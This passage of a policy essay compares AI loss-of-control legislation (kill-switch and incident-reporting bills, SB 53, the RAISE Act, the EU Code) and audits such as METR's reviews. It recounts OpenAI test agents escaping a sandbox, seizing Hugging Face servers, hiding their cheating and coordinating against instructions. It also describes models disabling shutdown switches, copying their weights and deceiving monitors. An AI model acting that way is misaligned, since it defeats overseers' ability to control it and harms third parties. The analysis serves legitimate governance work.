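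A report alone would not have stopped the runs, and staff who thought the evaluation could safely continue might not have filed one. Moran's bill deals with this problem best because it describes specific behaviour, such as gaining unauthorised access to systems. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident but doesn't define it, so OpenAI could have argued that it still had control because it could stop the runs. Combining Moran's descriptions with the 72-hour deadline would give a better rule than either bill has now.

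The outside assessors would probably not have found the flaws that let the agents out, since nobody knew about them. But they could have asked why OpenAI didn't monitor a test in which it encouraged models to hack, when it monitored many of its training runs. A competent assessor should think of that question, although the bill doesn't require anyone to ask it.

None of the three bills specifies who should compensate a company in Hugging Face's position. To encourage honest reporting, the AI Incident Reporting Act would prevent anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against that developer in court. Victims could still sue using other evidence.

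### Klonick's criticism

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the company's description of the incident was steering Congress towards the wrong remedy. She notes that OpenAI presented its models as so capable and determined that they fought their way out of confinement. This description is both an apology and an advertisement for the product, and it makes an off switch seem like the natural solution because it presents the problem as an overpowered machine.

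Klonick thinks the real problem was that OpenAI lowered its own safeguards, contained its models badly and exposed an outsider to harm. Nobody outside the company oversaw the test, OpenAI had no duty to disclose it beforehand, and its liability for the damage was unclear. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. These measures make sense even to someone who doesn't believe AI will ever turn on its makers, because ordinary companies also skimp on safety.

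Klonick adds that a poor choice would be hard to undo. She compares it to the privacy rules that covered the web in cookie notices, which are still in place although they achieve relatively little. She also doubts that the government needs a new shutdown power, because in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

Klonick is right that the AI Kill Switch Act does little about what went wrong in July. OpenAI's August report supports her by showing that staff had seen warnings for weeks, which she could not have known when she wrote. But OpenAI's publicity can't explain the bill's content, because the draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days. The idea of a rogue machine also didn't stop legislators from proposing other remedies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, covers internal use and contains two of the four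 measures she wants, incident reports and independent audits.

### The reply from supporters of shutdown powers

Safety researchers had warned for years that an AI agent might break out of containment and attack an outsider, as Klonick acknowledges. If they were right about that, their warnings about worse cases deserve more weight. A developer might notice the problem but be unable to stop the system, or refuse to stop it because it was earning too much money. Audits and liability would do little in the hours that followed. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that no advanced model should be in use "without a reliable off switch" (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*).

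The August report also gives some support to this side. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI did not report that the agents tried to prevent a shutdown, but a system with such access might be able to prevent one. It would be sensible to make developers prove that they can still shut a model down after it has broken into the computers around it.

Semafor raised an objection that is harder for the Act's supporters to answer. Capable models may hide their motives, disable the switch or copy themselves elsewhere, and Semafor reports that researchers have already caught models trying all three. A company can switch off its own machines but not a copy running on someone else's. A federal order may also be too slow. In July the agents went from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several clusters in about a day. The government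 would have to learn of an incident, consult two other officials and issue an order, so the company's own ability to act would matter far more in a fast-moving emergency. The federal order would be most useful against a company that refused to stop.

A shutdown requirement can therefore fit the risk of loss of control even though it doesn't fit the July incident. The bill as written would be much less useful against that risk because it doesn't cover internal models, and a model is likely to show dangerous new abilities inside the company before anyone sells it. Congress could fix this by covering internal models and ending the testing exclusion as soon as a model acts outside its test environment.

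### The bills and the White House accord in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November and take control of the chamber in January, so his influence over its agenda will grow. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

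The FRONTIER Act has caused a dispute because, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The original summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists California's SB 53 among the laws this provision targeted, so a federal bill on loss of control could have weakened a state law on the same subject. On 19 November, Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, published a revised summary describing a version that would keep stricter state laws, but the text of that version had not appeared by the end of the month.

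The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

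The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies then agreed to do. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

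These promises match the causes of the July incident better than a kill switch does, since an internal monitoring team or an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was ignoring warnings. But a company that breaks them faces no stated penalty. If the auditors can't inspect internal tests, the accord could become the kind of empty reassurance Edelman described. The first deadline has not yet passed, so it is too early to tell.

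OpenAI has already made changes of its own. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than anything in the bills, but OpenAI can drop it at any time.

### Did the right kind of trigger produce a better remedy?

The July incident drew Congress's attention to loss of control, which the deepfake and chatbot scandals had not done. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act would both impose duties on developers for models they use only internally. None of the American laws that followed the earlier scandals does so.

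But the right kind of trigger did not guarantee a law that fit it. The AI Kill Switch Act fits its trigger much less closely than the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule fits Elliston Berry's case. The best-fitting reporting rule showed foresight, since it came from a bill that Moran had written before the break-in.

The misuse scandals also led to binding laws, while the containment failure has so far led only to bills and promises. One reason may be that it had no sympathetic victim. Nobody died, and Hugging Face's chief executive called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done it all autonomously. But the comparison is still early, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act took about a year and a half to pass after the school incidents that prompted it, and the July bills are less than five months old. Any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, and having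 to reintroduce theirs would give Lieu and Moran an easy opportunity to rewrite the testing exclusion.

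## Rules that reduce both misuse and loss-of-control risk

Lawmakers can sometimes reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control with the same rule. Such a rule, called a *risk-agnostic mechanism*, works the same way whether the danger comes from a human user or the AI system itself. For example, a company's computers could raise an alarm whenever a secret file leaves the network, whether a spy or an AI agent is sending it. These rules partly solve the problem of badly aimed laws, because one passed after a misuse scandal could still reduce the risk of loss of control.

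Three sets of rules for frontier developers rely heavily on such mechanisms. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

### How the mechanisms work

An incident reporting rule requires a developer to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong with one of its models. If criminals find a way to make a model write attack software, or a developer catches a model tampering with its own monitoring, the authority can warn other developers, whose models may have the same problem. The rule probably helps more with loss of control than with misuse, because the victims of a cyberattack may go to the police even if the developer reports nothing,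 while only the developer's staff may know that a model misbehaved inside the company.

A frontier developer's staff may notice something that their managers would prefer not to report. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager, about a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously and must send them monthly updates. But the protection covers only people whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a model hiding its actions would have to rely on California's general whistleblower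 law.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks, and to follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The company can often use one test to assess both misuse and loss-of-control risk. If a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, a criminal could use it to attack, or the model could attack without being told to.

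Outside auditors can check whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. The EU Code has the strictest rules on this. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign it must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. California and New York only require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, so a company could apparently comply by explaining that it uses very few.

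A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The EU Code's security measures include a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encryption, and alerts when someone copies weights to a device outside the company's control. The Code also mentions limiting how fast data can leave the system. At ten gigabytes a day, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 200 days. These measures would obstruct a foreign spy and a model trying to copy itself equally well. The Code defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems".

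A shutdown rule, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, requires a developer to be able to stop its models quickly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such requirement. Cutting off one customer may be enough to end a case of misuse, while loss of control could require stopping every copy. The developer can't stop a copy that someone else is running, so its ability to shut down a model depends on keeping the weights secure.

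Liability makes developers pay for the harm their models do. Like liability for oil spills, it gives a company a reason to prevent even accidents that legislators did not foresee. It works less evenly across the two risks than the other mechanisms, because a developer can blame the criminal after a misuse incident but has fewer people to blame when a model acts on its own. Liability also deters less when the possible damage far exceeds what the company owns, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. The RAISE Act creates no new right for victims to sue, and under SB 53 only the state attorney general can seek the penalties for breaking the rules on frameworks and incident reports. Victims can still sue where other laws allow it.

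### Rules that mainly serve one risk

Customer screening is mostly a rule against misuse, since a model used only inside a company has no customers. A company might check who its customers are before letting them use a model's most advanced abilities in biology, so that a terrorist would find it harder to get help anonymously. Watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in AI-generated images, sound or text, helps people recognise fakes but would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a server.

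Limits on the AI agents a company uses internally mainly reduce loss-of-control risk. A rule might require a person's approval before an agent changes its own permissions, or forbid agents from working on the software that monitors them. These limits would not affect criminals using the company's public product, although they might stop a dishonest employee from using an agent to steal secrets.

These narrower rules can be worth having. For preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism, customer screening is probably a higher priority than a published framework. But narrower rules require lawmakers to decide in advance which danger matters, and they may base that decision on a recent scandal.

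### Definitions in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

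- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Misuse includes an AI helping someone with weapons, and loss of control includes an AI evading human oversight. A cyberattack that an AI carries out unsupervised is misuse if a person started it and loss of control if no one did.

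New York now uses the same definitions. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied incidents to harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, but the governor negotiated changes after the legislature passed it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

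New York's law requires a company to describe "in detail" in its framework how it "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, 2026), while California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. This small difference in wording could matter in court, although the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the two states' requirements for frameworks as identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

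The EU Code defines loss of control as a risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than evasion, since it would include a company forgetting how to shut down an old model that its other software depended on.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
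| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for a catastrophe | Same | No minimum number; one death can be enough |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
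| Internal use | Frameworks must cover it; risk summaries go to the state, normally every three months | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Risk management throughout development; a full assessment before a model goes on the market |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | The Code sets none; the Commission enforces the AI Act |
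| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; Commission enforcement of the underlying rules began in August 2026 |

Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and submit risk summaries. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but in both states only the large ones face a penalty for failing to report.

Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that ignores the EU's voluntary Code must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, and that the Commission can demand information, get access to a model or order a recall. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that the rules would cover only about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's computing threshold, which would leave regulators with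 fewer resources for each one.

### Two incidents under SB 53

Two hypothetical cases show how the reporting duty works. In one, a criminal with an ordinary customer account uses a frontier model to break into a chain of hospitals, lock its records and demand a ransom, causing $40 million of damage. In the other, an agent inside a developer's network exceeds its permissions by disabling its monitoring program and copying the model's weights to another machine. Nobody is hurt in either case.

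A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- **Weights:** someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- **Catastrophe:** one of the catastrophic risks defined above comes true and causes harm.
- **Injury:** loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

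The hospital attack involves no stolen weights, no loss of control and no model deceiving its developer, so it would be reportable only if it counted as a catastrophe. Its $40 million in damage is far too small for that, and even $1.2 billion might not be enough. The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the part about expert help applies only to weapons. A $1.2 billion attack would therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model at every step, but the developer would have to report it if the criminal chose a target and left the model to attack it alone.

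Whether the internal agent's behaviour must be reported depends first on whether it deceived anyone. Switching off its monitor in plain view would break the rules but arguably deceive nobody, whereas sending the monitor false readings so that everything looked normal would be deception. If there was deception, the developer would then have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that can hide from its monitor and copy its own weights seems to meet that test, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute this.

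| Event | Must the developer report it? | To whom, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal directs the attack; $40 million in damage | No | – |
| Criminal directs the attack; $1.2 billion in damage | Probably not | – |
| Model attacks without supervision; $1.2 billion in damage | Yes | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| Internal agent openly disables its monitor | Probably not | – |
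| Internal agent deceives its monitor and copies the weights | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| The same agent also puts lives in immediate danger | Yes, on the same condition | A suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours |

A developer's incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If the developer assesses the wider risk from its internal agents, it must also send the agency a summary of that assessment. An event too minor for an incident report might still appear in that summary.

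In New York, the same events will count from January, but the developer will have 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The EU Code treats the hospital attack differently, because it requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, regardless of who directed the model or how much the damage cost.

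The Code also lists a model copying its own weights as a breach to report within five days. But the Code gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own, and the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. A developer could therefore argue that a harmless copy is not a serious incident. The Commission could settle this by publishing guidance.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the same gap in SB 53. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in addition to escaping from the test. A reporting rule meant to cover both misuse and loss of control can still miss many cases of each.

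### Studies of incident rules

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, then applied them to ten incidents, including a state-sponsored cyberattack and an agent that pursued its own strategy against its operators' wishes. Five qualified for full escalation and two for a lesser alert, while three required no response.

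Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize SB 53 and the AI Act because most of the reporting triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never find out what that person did next. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, even if no one has died. Gomez and colleagues identify SB 53's deception clause as the only current trigger in these laws that clearly applies before anyone has been harmed. They say SB 53's clause on stolen model weights also covers property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower part of the statute. The reporting duty requires death or bodily injury.

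They also object that regulators assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. No single image was close to a catastrophe, but together they did great harm. The same could be true of loss of control, since a thousand small breaches of permission by one model may be a better warning than one large breach. EU rules already require financial companies to group computer failures that share a cause.

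The exercise is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring them. The researchers tested their own criteria but not the laws, which they criticised mainly from reading them. The criteria also worked poorly on near misses. They excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and triggered only an alert for the agent that defied its operators, so writing better definitions may be harder than criticising the existing ones.

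*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also raises concerns about near misses. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. The EU Code makes a start by requiring companies to reconsider a model's risks after a near miss and asking them to include relevant near misses when they report a serious incident. It doesn't require companies to file a separate report for a near miss that led to nothing worse.

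Incident reporting depends on someone noticing the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 publicly known incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that journalists, users, regulators or other outsiders had detected 95 percent of them. They found no public evidence of a report for 82.9 percent of the incidents that would require one under the AI Act.

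These figures are weak evidence that companies disobey reporting laws. The sample begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so many of the companies had no duty to report at the time. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that a public database also tends to miss problems that companies found and fixed quietly. They report that companies complied with the Act's monitoring rule in 87.5 percent of the incidents the companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3 percent of the rest. But they judged compliance partly by how an incident came to light, so their method produced some of that difference.

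### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside auditors might find what a company's own monitors miss. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, published a review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if some of them tried.

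Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

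This is more useful than a verdict of "low risk" alone. If the models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, a more capable model could be dangerous even if Anthropic's safeguards stayed the same.

The review also had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to censor or block the review. It didn't use that right, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish is in a weak position.

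Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that another risk, from AI speeding up AI research, had been low in July, but said that the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

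*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses. An accountant with similar ties to a company might not be allowed to audit it. The objection about authority seems the strongest. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked.

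A law could change that by giving auditors the right of access and the right to publish their conclusions. It could also set stricter limits on personal conflicts of interest. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the company. That wouldn't rule out friendships, though the Code also calls for suitable policies on conflicts of interest. Sarbanes-Oxley went further in 2002 by creating a permanent board to inspect the auditors.

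### Are these rules too general to work?

A rule meant to cover every danger may be too vague to prevent any. SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds for danger and penalises it for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company it can apply to. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

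A rule can cover many dangers and still be precise about what a company has to do. The 1938 drug law applied to any new drug and any poison, yet it specified exactly when companies had to apply and what they had to send in. The 1986 right-to-know law likewise required factories to report their emissions of hundreds of chemicals. A duty to report within 72 hours is equally precise. The vaguest parts of SB 53 are vague because they leave the standards to the companies, and legislators could tighten them without limiting the law to one risk. For example, they could require an independent test of whether a company's monitors detect an agent that hides its actions.

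When lawmakers know which danger is greater, a narrow rule aimed at it can reduce the total risk more than a broad rule would. Suppose misuse and loss of control each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. A narrow rule that halves the risk from misuse reduces the total by one percentage point, while a broad rule that cuts both risks by a fifth reduces it by 0.8 points. Now suppose misuse has a 1 percent chance and loss of control 3 percent, but a recent scandal has convinced lawmakers that misuse is the bigger problem. The narrow rule then reduces the total by only 0.5 points, while the broad rule still reduces it by 0.8. Broad rules are therefore most valuable when lawmakers are likely to misjudge which danger is greater, as they may be after a disaster.

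Broad rules can also help lawmakers write narrow ones. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with transparency and collect the evidence later regulation will need. This only works if the evidence reaches people who can use it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters reports that even the versions legislators see may omit whatever companies call trade secrets. New York's new oversight office will be able to demand more information under its own regulations, which could fill some of the gaps without another statute.

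The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the agency's first summary of critical safety incidents. At least three developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real systems, so if the summary lists no incidents, the most likely explanation will be that the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow.

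## How advocates have tried to keep new laws aimed at loss of control

People who worry about loss of control have tried several ways to get laws passed against it. In 2024 two groups campaigned against deepfakes, which already alarmed the public, and proposed a remedy that would have bound AI developers. Researchers have written plans for officials to follow once something goes wrong. Since 2025 campaigners have directly asked legislators to ban AI that people could not control.

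The passage of a law does not show that advocates influenced it, because legislators may adopt a similar idea for their own reasons. Advocates may also write an entire bill that does not pass. There is good evidence of influence when a sponsor credits an advocate or a bill uses text from the advocate's draft. Resemblance to an earlier proposal is weak evidence.

### Using deepfakes to reach developers

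ControlAI, a British non-profit, worked on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. According to FLI's *Combatting Deepfakes*, the campaign's supporters included ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

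Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, set out ControlAI's proposal. They describe a supply chain that starts with a handful of companies that train image and voice generators. Other companies offer these models to users or rent out the computers that run them. At the far end are billions of people who could make a deepfake, some of them in less than 30 seconds. Punishing only those people would not work, they argue, so the law should also make companies liable for negligence:

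- Developers would have to take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing sexual or fraudulent fakes, show that users could not easily get around these safeguards, and keep illegal material out of the training data.
- Companies that offer models or rent out computing power would have to watch for users making deepfakes and cut them off.

Miotti and Wasil compare the second duty to the checks that banks run on customers to prevent money laundering. The duty would have been hardest to meet for suppliers of software that people download and run themselves, because those suppliers can't see what people do with the software or take it back.

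Even if enacted in full, the proposal would have done little about loss of control. It would have required developers to test their safeguards, but only against people trying to make fakes. Checks on who rents large amounts of computing power might have helped more, since they could also show who was training powerful models.

Little of the proposal became law at the time. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* lists the support of 64 British legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament and draft bills for two countries, but no enacted law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 imposed no duties on developers.

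The closest match is the EU's recent ban on systems that generate intimate fakes. Miotti and Wasil had criticised a British bill that covered toolmakers only if they intended their products for making intimate images, because a company could deny that intention. The EU's text avoids this problem by also covering developers who fail to prevent foreseeable fakes. But it doesn't cover fraud, and it imposes no duty on companies that only rent out computers. The ban came almost three years after ControlAI published its proposal, and press reports attribute it to the Grok scandal, so it shows that the idea was workable but not that the campaign got it adopted.

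### Did the deepfake campaign mislead people?

In March 2025 ControlAI began the Direct Institutional Plan, a campaign against superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, explains the thinking behind it in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He believes that most policymakers had never heard that AI might cause human extinction, and that many policy groups worried too much about looking respectable.

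In the LessWrong discussion of this essay, a critic said that ControlAI's deepfake campaign had been misleading because it exaggerated the danger with cherry-picked statistics. The critic guessed that ControlAI had mostly wanted to slow down AI. Alfour denied misleading anyone. He replied that deepfakes do make fraud easier, and that most people find faked pornography of real people abhorrent whether or not they have heard of extinction risk. He also pointed out that his essay argued against running more campaigns like that one. He wrote that ControlAI had started with short campaigns partly to get its funding going.

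The complaint about statistics is partly justified. The campaign repeated a claim that deepfake fraud had risen by 3,000 percent in a year. The figure came from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks, and a percentage rise that large can start from a very small number. But the Grok scandal has since shown that the warnings about sexual deepfakes were well founded.

The charge about motive is a guess and hard to test. Neither group hid its wish to regulate developers. FLI's page is subtitled "Holding AI Developers Accountable in the United States", and Miotti and Wasil cite the idea of regulating AI as a technology instead of only its uses. But ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a short statement for the public, bases its argument only on sexual images, fraud and elections. Someone who supported the campaign for those reasons might feel used if they learned that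 the organisation's main worry was extinction. That is a practical risk as well as an ethical one, since advocates may need the same supporters again.

### Preparing for the first day

Other researchers have tried to make sure that officials recognise a loss-of-control incident when they see one. IST ran two exercises that simulated such an incident and found that policymakers knew little about the subject. In response, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven behaviours to watch for:

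- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that only looked right in training
- gradually drifting away from safe behaviour

On the first day of an incident, an official would compare the reports with this list and choose a warning level. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard that choice could be. The agents took over servers without permission. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they also tried to hide their cheating and coordinated while telling each other that they were violating their instructions. IST counts such coordination as manipulation, so the case met at least three of the indicators.

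| Level | Main signs | Does the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere | No |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests | Yes, if the whole episode counts as a test |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about one indicator | Yes, if the attack on Hugging Face counts as real use |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across real uses, or two indicators in one system | Yes |
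| 4 | Three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Probably |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm on a large scale | No, because OpenAI could stop the runs |

Level 4 seems to fit better, since Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. But a company that wanted to play down the incident could argue for Level 1, much as it could use the testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act. The scale also doesn't specify what officials should do at each level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave concrete measures to later papers, and they concede that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use.

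*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, sorts loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while *strict* loss of control means human extinction. The paper bases the boundary between the first two on the amount of economic damage that American agencies use to identify a national-level event.

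The July break-in was almost certainly a deviation on this scale. An official using IST's chart might therefore declare a severe warning while one using the playbook filed the same incident under minor harms. Both could be right, because the chart's rating depends mainly on what the system did and the playbook's on how much damage followed. Behaviour is the more useful measure for early warning, since a system may hide from its operators long before it causes a billion dollars of damage. The playbook's stricter categories guard against overusing the term "loss of control". Stix and colleagues worry that people who hear it applied to every odd incident will stop taking it seriously.

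Most of the playbook's advice applies before the first day. The playbook advises developers and users to ask whether an AI system needs each *affordance*, meaning each resource or opportunity to act, such as an internet connection, and to give it only the permissions its task requires. A reviewer following this advice would have questioned the sandbox's link to a service with internet access, which was one cause of the July incident.

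The playbook recommends emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect on the day of a disaster, so someone has to write them beforehand. Stix and colleagues think the plans will be needed even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals, because an ordinary malfunction in a system with enough access could also cause loss of control.

Some writers on AI safety want officials to commit in advance to how they will respond to an incident. A government could announce, for example, that if a model breaks into an outside company's computers, its developer must suspend the model until independent investigators have reported. On the first day after an incident, officials would only have to check whether the condition had been met. They would have less room to panic, or to accept a convenient excuse from a company they wanted to help. But people who have waited years for a warning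 shot may be tempted to see one in an ambiguous event.

None of this work has yet produced a law. Unlike the July bills, a warning scale has no sponsor or statutory text. A statute could still use one, for instance by requiring a report whenever an incident reached Level 2.

### Asking for the law directly

ControlAI's current campaign puts loss of control first. In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

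Bills from individual members, like this one, rarely become law in Britain, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose them to raise awareness. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused. Even if the bill passed, it would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic when they train models in the United States. The letter therefore also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

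A smaller proposal might have a better chance of passing. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister, as a last resort, order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten members from several parties supported the amendment. Attaching a proposal to a bill that is likely to pass is an old tactic, and it worked for the Congolese minerals rule in Dodd-Frank.

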